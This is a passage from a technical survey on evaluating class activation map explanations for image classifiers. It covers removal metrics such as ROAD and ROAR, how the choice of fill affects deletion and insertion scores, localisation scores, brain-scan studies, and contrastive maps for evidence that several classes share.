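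Rong and colleagues tested how much the outlines reveal by training a network on the masks alone, which show where pixels were removed. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy reached almost 80% for one method, compared with 85% for a network given the full images.

Their alternative, ROAD (Remove And Debias), fills in the removed pixels using noisy linear imputation, which a network can't easily recognise. It estimates each missing pixel from its eight neighbours, giving a weight of 1/6 to each of the four direct neighbours and 1/12 to each of the four diagonal ones. If the direct neighbours all have a brightness of 0.6 and the diagonal ones 0.3, the estimate is 4 × 0.6/6 + 4 × 0.3/12 = 0.5. If a neighbour is also missing, its value is another unknown, and the computer solves the equations for all the missing pixels together. ROAD then adds a little random noise to hide the exact pattern.

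Rong and colleagues tested the fill on eight methods, four of them versions of Integrated Gradients. They removed pixels in both orders, most relevant first and least relevant first, and retrained the network each time. With a constant fill, the two orders gave conflicting rankings of the four versions:

| Fill | Order of removal | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | Most relevant first | plain, variance, squared, smoothed |
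| Constant | Least relevant first | smoothed, plain, squared, variance |
| Noisy linear | Most relevant first | smoothed, plain, squared, variance |
| Noisy linear | Least relevant first | smoothed, plain, squared, variance |

The smoothed version averages the maps of several noisy copies of the image, the squared version averages the squares of those maps, and the variance version takes their variance. With the constant fill, which is ordinary ROAR, the smoothed version was the worst of the four in one order and the best in the other. Across all eight methods, the rank correlation between the two orders was −0.01 with the constant fill and 0.61 with the new fill.

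The new fill also made retraining nearly unnecessary. Rankings with and without retraining had a correlation of 0.84 when the most relevant pixels were removed first and 0.94 when the least relevant were removed first. With the constant fill, the correlations were 0.15 and 0.09. ROAD therefore tests the original network, so Gevaert and colleagues' objection to ROAR does not apply to it. Evaluating one method took 33 seconds with ROAD and 3,903 seconds with ROAR.

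Domeniconi and colleagues turn the two orders into one score per image:

ROAD = (1 / |K|) Σ_k (P_least,k − P_most,k)

K is a set of fractions, in their case 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. P_least,k is the confidence after removing the fraction k of pixels that the map ranks lowest, and P_most,k is the confidence after removing the fraction it ranks highest. If the P_least,k values are 0.9, 0.85, 0.7 and 0.5 and the P_most,k values are 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, the differences are 0.4, 0.65, 0.6 and 0.45, and the score is their mean, 0.525. Removing the lowest-ranked pixels is the same as inserting the highest-ranked ones, so this is in effect insertion minus deletion at four points, with a better fill for the removed pixels.

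A random ranking should score about zero, since both orders then remove equally important pixels on average. HalfCAM, the nearly uniform map that got good ADCC scores, gives almost no ranking. Domeniconi and colleagues found that HalfCAM and the other trivial maps they tried scored low on ROAD.

ROAD has weaknesses too. Even with the new fill, the correlation between the two orders is only about 0.6. Rong and colleagues reply that perfect agreement may not be desirable, because one method may be especially good at finding irrelevant pixels. Song and colleagues found that ROAD favours smooth maps, as ROAR does, and that Gaussian blur improved the score in 78 of 81 comparisons.

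The fill may also work less well for CAMs. The eight methods that Rong and colleagues tested were versions of Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation, which produce grainy maps, whereas the top-ranked pixels of a CAM usually form one large blob. Interpolating across a blob leaves a smooth patch, which may be easier for a network to detect than many small repairs.

### Changes that keep the image natural

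A more ambitious approach uses a generative model to paint a plausible background over the removed region, so that the altered image still resembles the training data. Picard and colleagues show how this can fail for a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow around them. A correct map ranks the snow first, but the generative model uses the rest of the picture to fill the gap with more snow. The classifier's confidence stays high, and the correct map gets a poor deletion score. In another of their examples, removing a random set of pixels and removing a structured set led to reconstructions with the same content, so both would get similar deletion scores. The scores therefore depend on the generative model as well as on the classifier.

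Picard and colleagues propose a fill made for each network instead. An optimiser searches for an image that produces activations close to zero in the layer before the output, so that the image gives the network no information about any class. In their tests, this fill removed information more effectively than the usual fills while staying closer to the training data. However, each network needs its own optimisation, which is not guaranteed to find the best image, and two networks end up with different fills. The tests also don't show that the fill ranks explanation methods correctly, which would require knowing the correct ranking.

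Instead of removing pixels, Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *EvalAttAI*, multiply the map by 0.1, add it to the image, measure the network's accuracy, and repeat. A faithful map should change the important pixels most and so reduce accuracy fastest. For all three networks they tested on CIFAR-10, the two best-scoring methods were the plain gradient and the gradient averaged over noisy copies of the image, and Grad-CAM came last.

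A test made of small changes to the image favours the plain gradient, because the gradient is by definition the direction in which a small change affects the output most. Nielsen and colleagues expected the gradient to do well for a different reason, that it works directly on the trained network. A Grad-CAM map has a single value per position, so adding it to a photograph mainly brightens a region. This hardly affects accuracy, but that is weak evidence about whether the network relies on the region.

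### How much the choice of fill matters

Picard and colleagues also tested how much the choice of fill affects the ranking of methods. They scored 14,000 explanations for ResNet50V2 with 11 fills, and 6,000 for a vision transformer with 9. The fills included black, average colours, two kinds of noise, shuffled pixels and images with scrambled frequency components.

On both networks, deletion rankings changed so much with the fill that a researcher could favour a particular method by choosing the fill. Insertion rankings were much steadier on ResNet50V2 and somewhat less steady on the transformer. The ranking still depended on the fill when deletion scores were subtracted from insertion scores.

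Insertion's steadiness is only limited evidence that it is a good test. Insertion starts with pure fill, so it gives a higher score to any map that quickly makes the image look normal again, whichever fill the test uses. Picard and colleagues measured how unusual the image was for the network at each step, using its distance from the nearest training image in the network's own features. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from out-of-distribution images. Most of the deletion score comes from steps where the photograph is largely intact. In the worked example above, 84% of the area comes from the first half of the removal.

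The best deletion order can depend on the fill, even for the same network and image. Suppose the output is a weighted sum of pixel brightnesses. Pixel A has weight 4 and brightness 0.5, and pixel B has weight 2 and brightness 0.9. Replacing A with black lowers the output by 4 × 0.5 = 2, and replacing B lowers it by 1.8, so the best order starts with A. With a mid-grey fill of 0.5, replacing A changes nothing and replacing B lowers the output by 0.8, so the best order starts with B.

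Picard and colleagues generalize the result for black. They prove that in such a model, the best methods under deletion are those that multiply each pixel's weight by its brightness. They also claim that adding random noise between 0 and 1 makes ranking by weight alone the best. Their proof of this appears to reverse the order, because such noise brightens pixels on average, and brightening the pixels with the largest weights first would raise the output. The example with grey shows that their broader point still holds.

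Two years earlier, however, Gevaert and colleagues had judged different fills of the same metric to be largely redundant. On ImageNet, deletion scores computed with a constant fill, blur and noise correlated with each other at 0.75 to 0.87. Insertion scores computed with noise correlated less with the other two, at 0.54 and 0.60. But they averaged these correlations over methods, so the figures mainly show that an image with a high score under one fill tends to have a high score under another. A photograph that the network classifies easily may score high on deletion with any fill. The ranking of methods, which Picard and colleagues examined, can still change. However, Picard and colleagues didn't test blur, which is common in work on CAMs, or noisy linear imputation, so their results don't show how unstable those two are.

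Some recent papers use several fills. *Learn to Rank* (2026) averages its scores over black, the mean colour and blur. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) optimises maps directly for insertion and deletion and evaluates them with two fills. Averaging makes it harder for a method to rank first just because one fill happens to favour it, but the average still depends on which fills are included. Separate results for each fill would show whether a method still leads when the fill changes.

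### When the scores disagree

Nielsen and colleagues compared six methods on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, using a standard network, one trained on noisy images and a Bayesian one, which also tracks uncertainty. Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients nearly swapped places between the two metrics:

| Rank out of six | Standard | Noise-trained | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, deletion | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Grad-CAM, insertion | 1 | 1 | 1 |
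| Integrated Gradients, deletion | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients, insertion | 6 | 6 | 5 |

On insertion, Grad-CAM was the only method that did significantly better than restoring pixels at random, but on deletion it did worse than removing them at random. The ROAR results are more consistent with insertion, as ROAR ranked Grad-CAM above Integrated Gradients on the same dataset in both the 2019 and 2021 papers.

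How coarse or fine the maps are probably explains much of this. Integrated Gradients scatters its top-ranked pixels. Removing them covers the image in specks unlike anything an ordinary network was trained on, so confidence falls quickly. Restoring them gives specks on a blank background, which are hard to recognise. A network retrained for ROAR can learn to classify images despite the specks. Grad-CAM's top-ranked pixels are more likely to form a connected region, which is easier to recognise on its own and harder to compensate for when removed. Gevaert and colleagues also suggest that coarseness explains why coarse and fine methods do well on different metrics. However, Nielsen and colleagues took Grad-CAM from the network's first convolutional layer, whereas most papers use the last, so the exact ranks may not apply to ordinary CAMs.

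A similar difference appears in maps for segmentation, the task of labelling every pixel in an image. *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (2026) found that insertion and deletion ranked the methods differently, and that insertion tended to favour broader maps. The paper therefore uses insertion only as a supplementary check.

Among ordinary CAM methods the problem is different: the scores barely separate them. Englebert and colleagues tested 2,000 ImageNet photographs with a blurred fill:

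| Method | VGG-16 insertion | VGG-16 deletion | ResNet-50 insertion | ResNet-50 deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.58 | 0.18 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.57 | 0.19 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| Score-CAM | 0.59 | 0.19 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| Layer-CAM | 0.58 | 0.14 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Poly-CAM | 0.61 | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.28 |

On ResNet-50, the first three methods have identical scores to two decimal places. On VGG-16, Score-CAM does 0.01 better than Grad-CAM on insertion and 0.01 worse on deletion.

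Poly-CAM, proposed by Englebert and colleagues, has the best insertion score on both networks, about 0.02 above the other methods in the table. Because the fill can matter so much, a lead of that size with one kind of blur is weak evidence of a better explanation. Englebert and colleagues are cautious about the metrics and call visual assessment the "golden standard", but looking at a map mostly tests whether it is plausible.

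### Only the order counts

Deletion, insertion, ROAR and ROAD use the map only to rank the pixels. Changing the map's values without changing the ranking therefore leaves the score the same, however different the map looks.

Domeniconi and colleagues raised every value of a Grad-CAM++ map to the power 1/8. This leaves a pixel at 1 unchanged but raises one at 0.1 to 0.75 and one at 0.01 to 0.56, so a map with a bright object on a dark background becomes bright nearly everywhere. The map's ROAD score stayed at 0.71 because it depends only on the order of the pixels, which had not changed. Their composite score, ARCC, also depends on the map's values, and it fell from 0.83 to 0.63.

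People read a heatmap by its colours. They would conclude from the altered map that the model used almost the whole image, and from the original that it used a small part. At most one of these conclusions can be right, and a score based on order doesn't show which one, or where the important region ends.

Ties cause a further problem. If ReLU has set 60% of a CAM to zero, the map does not rank those pixels against each other, so the software needs a rule for ordering them. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* breaks ties row by row. With such a rule, the "least relevant" 20% of the pixels might be a strip along one edge of the photograph, and part of the map's ROAD score would depend on what was in that strip.

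## Scores from comparing the map with the object's outline

The metrics covered so far run the classifier on altered pictures, so their scores depend partly on how it reacts to black patches or blur. Localisation metrics avoid this by comparing the map with a box or outline that a person has drawn around the object. They don't run the classifier again, so the model affects the score only through the map.

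### Four localisation scores

The pointing game uses only the map's brightest point. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016) introduced it in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*. They counted a hit if the brightest point fell on an object of the target class, then averaged the hit rates over the classes. They widened each object by 15 pixels because the CAMs they tested had only seven cells along the image's shorter side, too few to place a peak precisely.

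A method can do fairly well at this without using the image. On PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of everyday photographs with boxes around the objects, always pointing at the centre scored 69.5%, compared with 80.8% for CAM. On a harder subset, where the target objects cover less than a quarter of the image and another kind of object is present, pointing at the centre scored 42.6% and CAM scored 61.9%.

Ties for the map's maximum value can also raise the score. Quantus, a software package for evaluating explanations, counts a hit if any of the tied pixels lies on the object. This helps methods that give a whole patch the same value. *Playing the network backward* (2026) found that two such methods, LIME and KernelSHAP, lost most of their advantage when the test picked one of the tied pixels at random. Under the Quantus rule, Fake-CAM would score about 100%, because nearly all its pixels tie for the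 maximum.

The energy-based pointing game, which Wang and colleagues introduced with Score-CAM, uses the whole map:

Energy score = (sum of map values inside the box) / (sum of all map values)

On 500 ImageNet photographs in which the object filled at most half the image, Score-CAM put 63.7% of the map's total value inside the box and Grad-CAM put 48.1%. Some papers compute the same share with an exact outline, or mask, instead of a box. *Respect the Model* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2024) calls this Attribution Localization, and other papers call it Relevance Mass Accuracy.

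A uniform map gets an energy score equal to the fraction of the image that the object fills. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues therefore also report the lift, which divides the energy score by that fraction, so a uniform map always has a lift of 1.

Intersection over union, or IoU, first turns the map into a region, for example by keeping everything above half the maximum. It then divides the area the region and the object share by the total area they cover together.

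Suppose an image has 100 cells and the object fills 40 of them. One map highlights 4 cells, all on the object. Another highlights 60 cells, 36 of them on the object. A third highlights the whole image. In each map, the highlighted cells are equally bright except for a very slightly brighter one at the object's centre.

| | Spot | Blob | Whole image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | hit | hit | hit |
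| Energy score | 100% | 60% | 40% |
| Lift | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| IoU | 10% | 56% | 40% |

The spot scores well on energy but has a lower IoU than a map that highlights everything. Zhang, Lin and colleagues saw a similar reversal between two versions of their method. The contrastive version subtracts a map for "not this class", which usually leaves only the most distinctive part of the object. With the GoogleNet network, its pointing accuracy on VOC was 85.1%, compared with 79.3% for the plain version. But when they drew boxes from the maps on ImageNet, the contrastive version's boxes were wrong for 57.0% of the images and the plain version's for 38.7%.

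### What if the model used something else?

All four scores use the object's location as the correct answer. They can measure faithfulness only if the model based its output on the object, but papers often assume that it did. *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a survey of explanation methods for object detectors, says that a higher energy score indicates more focus on the object and "higher fidelity" in the explanation.

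A faithful map scores badly if the model relied on the background, as the map of the printed cross would in the X-ray example. Zhang, Lin and colleagues show a less artificial case, where the map for "sink" highlighted the faucet. They list it as a failure and explain that sinks and faucets often appear together. But a network trained on such photographs may recognise sinks by their faucets. If so, the map is correct but counts as a miss in the pointing game. Somani and Prasad, in *Rethinking Explainer Trust*, give similar examples from bird photographs, where a classifier may rely on the perch or the foliage.

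The opposite error is a map that finds the object but does little to explain the decision. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues found a likely case while testing maps on brain scans. They replaced the weights in the classifier's final stage with random numbers, so that the network could no longer classify anything. The rank correlation between the maps from before and after was 0.33 for Grad-CAM and 0.92 for Layer-CAM, which weights each cell of a feature map by its own positive gradient.

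Layer-CAM nevertheless had the best pointing-game score of the eight existing methods in the study, with 30.7% against 19.9% for Grad-CAM. This score is weak evidence that Layer-CAM explains the classification, because it would probably have pointed at many of the same places if the network's final stage had been random. The trained network may well have used the tumours that Layer-CAM pointed at.

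### Localisation and faithfulness in brain scans

Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues ran these tests to evaluate their own method, SVD-Fusion CAM. Grad-CAM gives each feature map a single weight, whereas SVD-Fusion CAM gives it a separate weight at every position. It arranges the gradients in a table with a row for each position and a column for each feature map. A singular value decomposition then splits the table into patterns, and the method takes its weights from the one to three strongest patterns. The multi-scale version adds a map from an earlier layer with a finer grid.

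The study used two datasets with very different object sizes. In 1,401 photographs from PASCAL VOC 2012, the boxes covered 44.4% of the image on average. In 859 brain scans from BRISC 2025, exact tumour masks covered about 3.3%. The results for six of the ten maps were:

| Method | BRISC lift | BRISC pointing | BRISC IoU | VOC lift | VOC pointing | VOC IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVD-Fusion, multi-scale | 2.31 | 43.3% | 15.4% | 1.71 | 94.7% | 26.1% |
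| SVD-Fusion, single layer | 2.19 | 25.8% | 14.9% | 1.72 | 91.2% | 29.0% |
| HiResCAM | 2.02 | 25.4% | 14.4% | 1.63 | 91.4% | 34.8% |
| Grad-CAM | 1.65 | 19.9% | 11.8% | 1.53 | 89.0% | 37.8% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 1.76 | 23.6% | 12.8% | 1.40 | 88.2% | 42.8% |
| Layer-CAM | 1.67 | 30.7% | 14.7% | 1.37 | 84.8% | 39.8% |

On VOC, ranking the maps by IoU almost reverses their ranking by lift. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues attribute their low IoU to the metric, which favours diffuse maps when objects are large. A map covering the whole image would average 44.4% IoU, higher than any of the ten maps, which supports their explanation. But lift has the opposite bias, favouring a concentrated map even if the model used the whole object.

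The gain in pointing on BRISC, from 25.8% to 43.3%, comes from the finer grid. Pituitary tumours cover 1.4% of the scan on average, or 0.9 cells of the last layer's 8 × 8 grid. After upsampling, a map's peak lies at the centre of a cell, so a tumour that falls between the centres can't contain the peak, whatever weights the method chooses. Grad-CAM++ hit only 0.7% of these tumours. Adding a 30 × 30 grid raised SVD-Fusion CAM's score on these tumours from 7.3% to 27.7%.

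The faithfulness scores, measured on 180 images from each dataset, did not improve to match. On BRISC, the multi-scale version's insertion score was 0.847, nearly the same as the single-layer version's 0.845. Its deletion score was worse, at 0.510 against 0.453. On VOC, HiResCAM did slightly better than both versions on insertion and deletion, although its lift was lower.

Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues blame the deletion test for the poor result on BRISC. They argue that with a finer map, the test removes scattered pixels, which damages the image less coherently than removing a single block, and that altered brain scans are especially unlike the training images. This is possible, but scatter alone doesn't explain a bad score, because the scattered maps of Integrated Gradients did well on deletion in the CIFAR-10 comparison by Nielsen and colleagues.

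They also discuss a case where localisation and faithfulness may disagree. Gliomas and meningiomas, two types of brain tumour, fill similar numbers of cells in the last layer (2.5 and 3.0). But the multi-scale version had a median lift of 1.73 on gliomas and 4.20 on meningiomas, and in the pointing game it hit 23.6% of gliomas and 75.1% of meningiomas. Meningiomas have sharp edges, so the evidence for them probably lies mostly inside the mask. Gliomas spread into the surrounding tissue and cause swelling and displacement outside the mask. If the classifier uses those signs, a faithful map should highlight them too, which will lower its localisation score.

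This explanation fits the anatomy, but the same scores could mean that the method makes worse maps for gliomas. To find out, one could alter the tissue around the tumour and see whether the classifier's confidence in "glioma" falls.

In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) changed the network instead of the CAM method. They trained one brain-tumour classifier in the usual way and another that was also trained to make its Grad-CAM map for a flipped or cropped scan match the flipped or cropped map of the original. The training didn't use tumour masks.

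| | Usual training | Extra goal |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | 27.2% | 36.0% |
| Share of map inside the mask | 11.2% | 18.0% |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Removal of whole patches (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Both localisation scores improved, but the three faithfulness scores moved in different directions. The study shows that localisation can clearly improve without a clear gain in faithfulness. It doesn't prove that faithfulness stayed the same, because the changes in insertion and deletion were no larger than the usual variation between groups of patients. With this dataset, it is also risky to assume that the model used the tumour, because earlier work found that a classifier can predict the tumour type from other cues, such as which slice of the brain the scan shows.

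### Maps as a starting point for segmentation

Localisation scores also matter for weakly supervised segmentation, which has little to do with explanation. Training a network to label every pixel normally requires exact outlines, which are expensive to draw. Weakly supervised methods use only image-level labels such as "sheep". Researchers train a classifier on these labels, compute its CAMs and keep the bright regions as rough outlines, called seeds. They then train the segmentation network using the seeds as labels.

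A good segmentation seed covers the whole object, but a classifier may need only part of it. Somani and Prasad point out that a map that highlights only a bird's belly can be faithful to the classifier and still be a poor seed. Extending the map to the rest of the bird would improve the seed but misrepresent what the classifier used.

Cai and Abhayaratne (2025) designed *Region-CAM* to fill in objects in this way. It first adds up the positive gradients of the class score from several layers. It then groups positions with similar features into ten clusters per layer and replaces each value with its cluster's average. It starts with a deep layer, whose clusters separate the object from the background, and ends with a shallow one, whose clusters follow the object's edges.

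On the PASCAL VOC training images, Region-CAM's seeds reached a mean IoU of 60.1%, compared with 46.5% for the original CAM. The summed gradients alone reached 54.1%, so the averaging added the other six points.

Suppose a bird fills 100 cells. The 20 head cells have a value of 1, the 80 body cells have 0.1, and the background has 0. If the whole bird forms one cluster, averaging gives each of its cells 0.28, and scaling raises them to 1. With a cutoff at half the maximum, the IoU rises from 20% to 100%. The new map is a perfect seed, but it no longer shows that the head cells had ten times the value of the body cells. The clusters don't depend on the target class, so averaging adds no information about which parts of the bird the model used to identify it.

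Cai and Abhayaratne distinguish methods for explaining a classifier from methods for weakly supervised tasks, but they also present an occlusion test as evidence that Region-CAM finds the regions that matter most to the prediction. They hid every pixel where the map exceeded 85% of its maximum and measured VGG-16's accuracy on ImageNet. Accuracy fell from 70.0% to 57.2% with Region-CAM, 62.5% with Grad-CAM and 68.5% with Layer-CAM.

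This test uses a fixed cutoff, so the area hidden can vary between maps. In the bird example, the cutoff would hide 20 cells before averaging and all 100 afterwards, so the averaged map would cause a larger fall just because it hides more of the bird. A fair comparison would hide the same number of pixels for every method, as deletion does.

### When localisation is a fair test

Somani and Prasad note that a map may overlap poorly with the object either because the explanation method is flawed or because the map is faithful to a biased model. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues suggest using localisation scores to find classifiers that rely on context, which makes sense only if the maps are already known to be faithful. Using the same scores to compare CAM methods requires a model already known to use the object.

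Researchers can sometimes establish that a classifier relies on the object alone. They can train it on objects pasted onto random backgrounds, which carry no information about the class, and then check that its confidence hardly changes when they swap the background. Synthetic images with known evidence allow even tighter control. A classifier trained on ordinary photographs can also use an object's surroundings, so researchers can't assume that it relies only on the object.

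If the model is known not to use background cues, a map that is bright mainly on the background is wrong, so a low energy score or a miss in the pointing game is evidence against the map. IoU is still a poor test, because the model may have used only part of the object. A high energy score is limited evidence for a map, because it doesn't depend on where inside the outline the bright area lies. If two bird species differ only in the head and wing, a map that highlights the tail can still score 100%.

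## Image regions shared by several classes and whether a map should show them

A map can highlight only the object and still not show why the model chose one label over a similar one. The blue grosbeak and the grandala are both blue birds that differ mainly in the colour of their wings. *Finer-CAM* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) computed Grad-CAM maps for both species from one photograph of a blue grosbeak. The two maps were nearly identical and mostly highlighted the blue body.

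The body is a class-shared region because its features support both "blue grosbeak" and "grandala". The wings are a class-discriminative region because their features support "blue grosbeak" more than "grandala". Whether a region is shared or discriminative depends on the contrast set, meaning the other classes in the comparison. If the contrast set contained only "crow", the blue body would be class-discriminative.

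### Evidence shared by every class cancels

In the networks of Zhou and colleagues, each logit is a weighted sum. Write a_k for the average of feature map k over all positions, and leave out the constant that some networks add for each class:

S_c = Σ_k w_k^c a_k

Each weight can be split into two parts, w_k^c = m_k + d_k^c. Here m_k is the mean weight of feature k over all classes, and d_k^c is the difference between class c's weight and that mean. The logit then splits in the same way:

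S_c = Σ_k m_k a_k + Σ_k d_k^c a_k = M + D_c

M is the same for every class, so softmax cancels it:

p_c = exp(M + D_c) / Σ_j exp(M + D_j) = exp(D_c) / Σ_j exp(D_j)

The map also splits into a part that is the same for all classes, Σ_k m_k A_k, and a class-specific part. An ordinary CAM shows their sum, although the shared part cancels out of every probability. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues described this cancellation in *Not Just A Black Box* (2016), an early account of DeepLIFT, another method for scoring inputs. They recommended subtracting the mean weight before computing the scores.

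Suppose a network has three classes and three features, each with an average of 1 in a photograph of a husky:

| Weight | Husky | Shih-tzu | Tabby cat | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Dog's muzzle | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Husky's face markings | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The logits are 9, 6 and 3, which give "husky" a probability of 0.950. Removing the fur lowers each logit by 3, to 6, 3 and 0, so all three probabilities stay the same. A CAM for "husky" would still show the fur as brightly as the face markings.

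Only two of the three classes, husky and Shih-tzu, share the muzzle, so it can't distinguish between them, but it is evidence against the cat. Without the muzzle, the logits are 6, 3 and 3, and the probability of "husky" falls to 0.909. Without the face markings, the probability falls much further, to 0.488.

*ECSEL* (2026), a paper on classifiers built from explicit equations, derives the general rule. For a linear last layer it becomes

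∂p_c / ∂a_k = p_c (w_k^c − Σ_j p_j w_k^j)

Strengthening a feature therefore raises a class's probability only if the feature's weight for that class exceeds its average weight over all classes, where each class counts in proportion to its probability. For "husky", the difference in brackets is 0 for fur, 0.007 for the muzzle and 0.149 for the face markings. The muzzle's value is small because the muzzle counts against only the cat, whose probability is already just 0.002.

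Wang and Wang (2022), in *Why Not Other Classes?*, argue against explaining a single logit, because adding the same amount to a feature's weight for every class brightens that feature in every map without changing any prediction. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) gives an extreme example. After a network was altered, Grad-CAM maps computed from its logits highlighted the upper left corner of the image for every class, although its probabilities had not changed.

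That network was deliberately altered, and in ordinary networks the part shared by all classes is probably small. Plain gradient descent with the usual loss changes a feature's class weights by amounts that add up to zero, so their mean keeps its random starting value. Weight decay, which is common and shrinks all weights during training, pulls this mean towards zero. Most of the shared evidence in real maps is therefore likely to resemble the muzzle, which supports some classes and counts against the rest. The cancellation alone is not a reason to leave such evidence out of a map.

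### Why this class at all, or why not a similar one?

Whether a map should show the muzzle depends on the question the map is meant to answer. *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) describes Grad-CAM as answering "Why P?", where P is the predicted class. If the question is why the model predicted "husky" at all, the map should show the muzzle, because the model used it to rule out the cat. The breast MRI study's strict definition of faithfulness, which requires a map to show all influential regions, also favours including the muzzle.

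A practical reason to include shared evidence is that a classifier can rely on the same misleading cue for several classes. Suppose it uses snow to recognise both huskies and malamutes. A map of what separates the two breeds leaves out the snow, so an engineer who sees only that map won't find the problem. Zhang, Gu and colleagues say that removing shared backgrounds is an advantage of their method. In one of their examples, Grad-CAM highlighted a beach that may have biased the classifier, and their method dimmed it. But the classifier may still have used the beach to rule out birds that live elsewhere.

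The argument for leaving out shared evidence is that people who ask why an image received a label implicitly ask why it didn't receive another. Wang and Wang support this claim with work in philosophy and psychology. Xie, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Two-Stage Holistic and Contrastive Explanation of Image Classification*, show that an ordinary map can fail to distinguish the evidence for two labels. The network GoogleNet gave a photograph of a screwdriver probabilities of 0.49 for "screwdriver" and 0.38 for "syringe". Grad-CAM's maps for the two labels were almost identical, so they located the object but didn't show what favoured either label. Maps that contrasted the labels highlighted the handle for "screwdriver" and the shaft for "syringe".

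Both maps can be faithful to the same network. The ordinary map is meant to show all the evidence for "screwdriver", and the contrastive map is meant to show why the model preferred "screwdriver" to "syringe", so either is wrong only if someone presents it as the other.

Some papers describe the choice as between the logit and the probability. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) finds logits more useful for locating a class. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) argues that gradients of the probability better capture the input's effect on a class.

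Oh and Noh (2025), in *Beyond Softmax*, also object to the arbitrary shared part, but they fix it by stopping the classes from competing. They add a second final stage to a trained network and train it to give a separate yes-or-no answer for each class. Each answer comes from a sigmoid, a function that turns one logit into a probability without using the others. An equal increase in all the logits now changes the outputs, so the shared part is no longer arbitrary. The original stage still chooses the label, and the new one produces the map.

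In the paper's tests on photographs of birds and cars, the new maps had a lower (better) Average Drop in 17 of 20 comparisons. For Grad-CAM on ResNet-50 and the bird photographs, Average Drop fell from 46.4% to 19.1%, while Increase in Confidence barely changed, from 13.1% to 13.2%. For the original CAM on VGG-16 and the car photographs, Average Drop got worse, rising from 31.5% to 43.6%, although the paper describes the gains as "without exception or trade-offs".

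A more basic objection is that the map explains the new stage, not the original stage that made the prediction. The new stage also contrasts classes. Every photograph of a Shih-tzu is a "no" example for "husky", so training discourages the network from relying on features the two breeds share.

### Subtracting the other classes

The simplest way to remove shared evidence is to subtract another class's weights from the target's. The result depends heavily on which class one subtracts. For the husky, the weights become:

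| Comparison | Fur | Muzzle | Face markings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary CAM) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Mean of all three classes | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Shih-tzu | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Tabby cat | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Both other classes, weighted by probability | 0 | 0.14 | 3 |

Wang and Wang recommend the weighting in the last row. It gives each competing class s the weight α_s = p_s / (1 − p_c), so a class that the model nearly chose counts for more than one it had almost ruled out. They also show that for Grad-CAM without its ReLU, this weighted contrast produces the same map as starting from the probability instead of the logit, apart from a constant factor. For a linear last layer, this follows from the rule in *ECSEL*:

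∂p_c / ∂a_k = p_c (1 − p_c) (w_k^c − Σ_{s≠c} α_s w_k^s)

The factor 1 − p_c explains why the gradients nearly vanished on Cai's axolotl image, where p_c was almost exactly 1.

Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated the experiments using VGG-16 and photographs of 200 bird species. They chose images whose second most likely class had a probability above 0.1, and compared only the top two classes. On average, the second class had 28.8% of their combined probability. When they kept the regions that supported the second class and blurred the rest, its share rose to 46.1% with ordinary Grad-CAM and 75.9% with the weighted contrast. Filling the rest with black or the average colour instead gave nearly the same results.

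This is good evidence that the weighted map finds what separates the two classes, but not that the ordinary map is wrong about the logit. In another experiment, Eriksson and colleagues changed images slightly in the direction given by each explanation. Changes based on the weighted explanation raised the target's probability more, while those based on the ordinary one raised its logit more, which matches the output each explanation was meant to explain.

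They also found that subtracting the mean of the other classes gave maps extremely similar to the originals. They attribute this to the tiny factor that scales each subtracted class. A fuller explanation is that in trained networks, each feature's weights average close to zero across classes. If the average over all C classes is exactly zero, subtracting the mean of the other classes multiplies the target class's weight by C / (C − 1). With 200 classes, that brightens the whole map by 0.5% and leaves its pattern unchanged.

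In *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, Kim, Han and Kwak (2026) use a related step called class-centring. They compute a Grad-CAM-style score for every class at each position of the last convolutional layer, subtract the mean over all classes at that position, and set negative results to zero. They then trace the remaining scores back to the pixels.

Centring the weights, by subtracting their mean across classes, removes exactly the part that softmax cancels, but it may leave most of the evidence shared by similar classes. About 120 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are dog breeds. If a muzzle feature has a weight of 3 for every breed and 0 for every other class, the mean is 0.36, so centring still leaves "husky" with a weight of 2.64.

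Kim, Han and Kwak tested the step on 752 ImageNet photographs:

| | VGG-16, share inside outline | VGG-16, fidelity | ResNet-50, share inside outline | ResNet-50, fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No centring | 0.490 | 0.068 | 0.507 | 0.075 |
| Centring only | 0.404 | 0.071 | 0.439 | 0.078 |
| Centring, negatives set to zero | 0.561 | 0.069 | 0.576 | 0.082 |

Fidelity, measured here as the correlation between the map's values and the fall in the target's logit when random sets of pixels turn black, hardly changed. The share of the map inside the object's outline fell after centring and rose only when negative values were also set to zero. No version set negatives to zero without centring, so the comparison can't show how much centring contributed to the gain. The scores did change after centring alone, which suggests that the part shared by all classes was not negligible in these two networks.

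### Finer-CAM and relative drop

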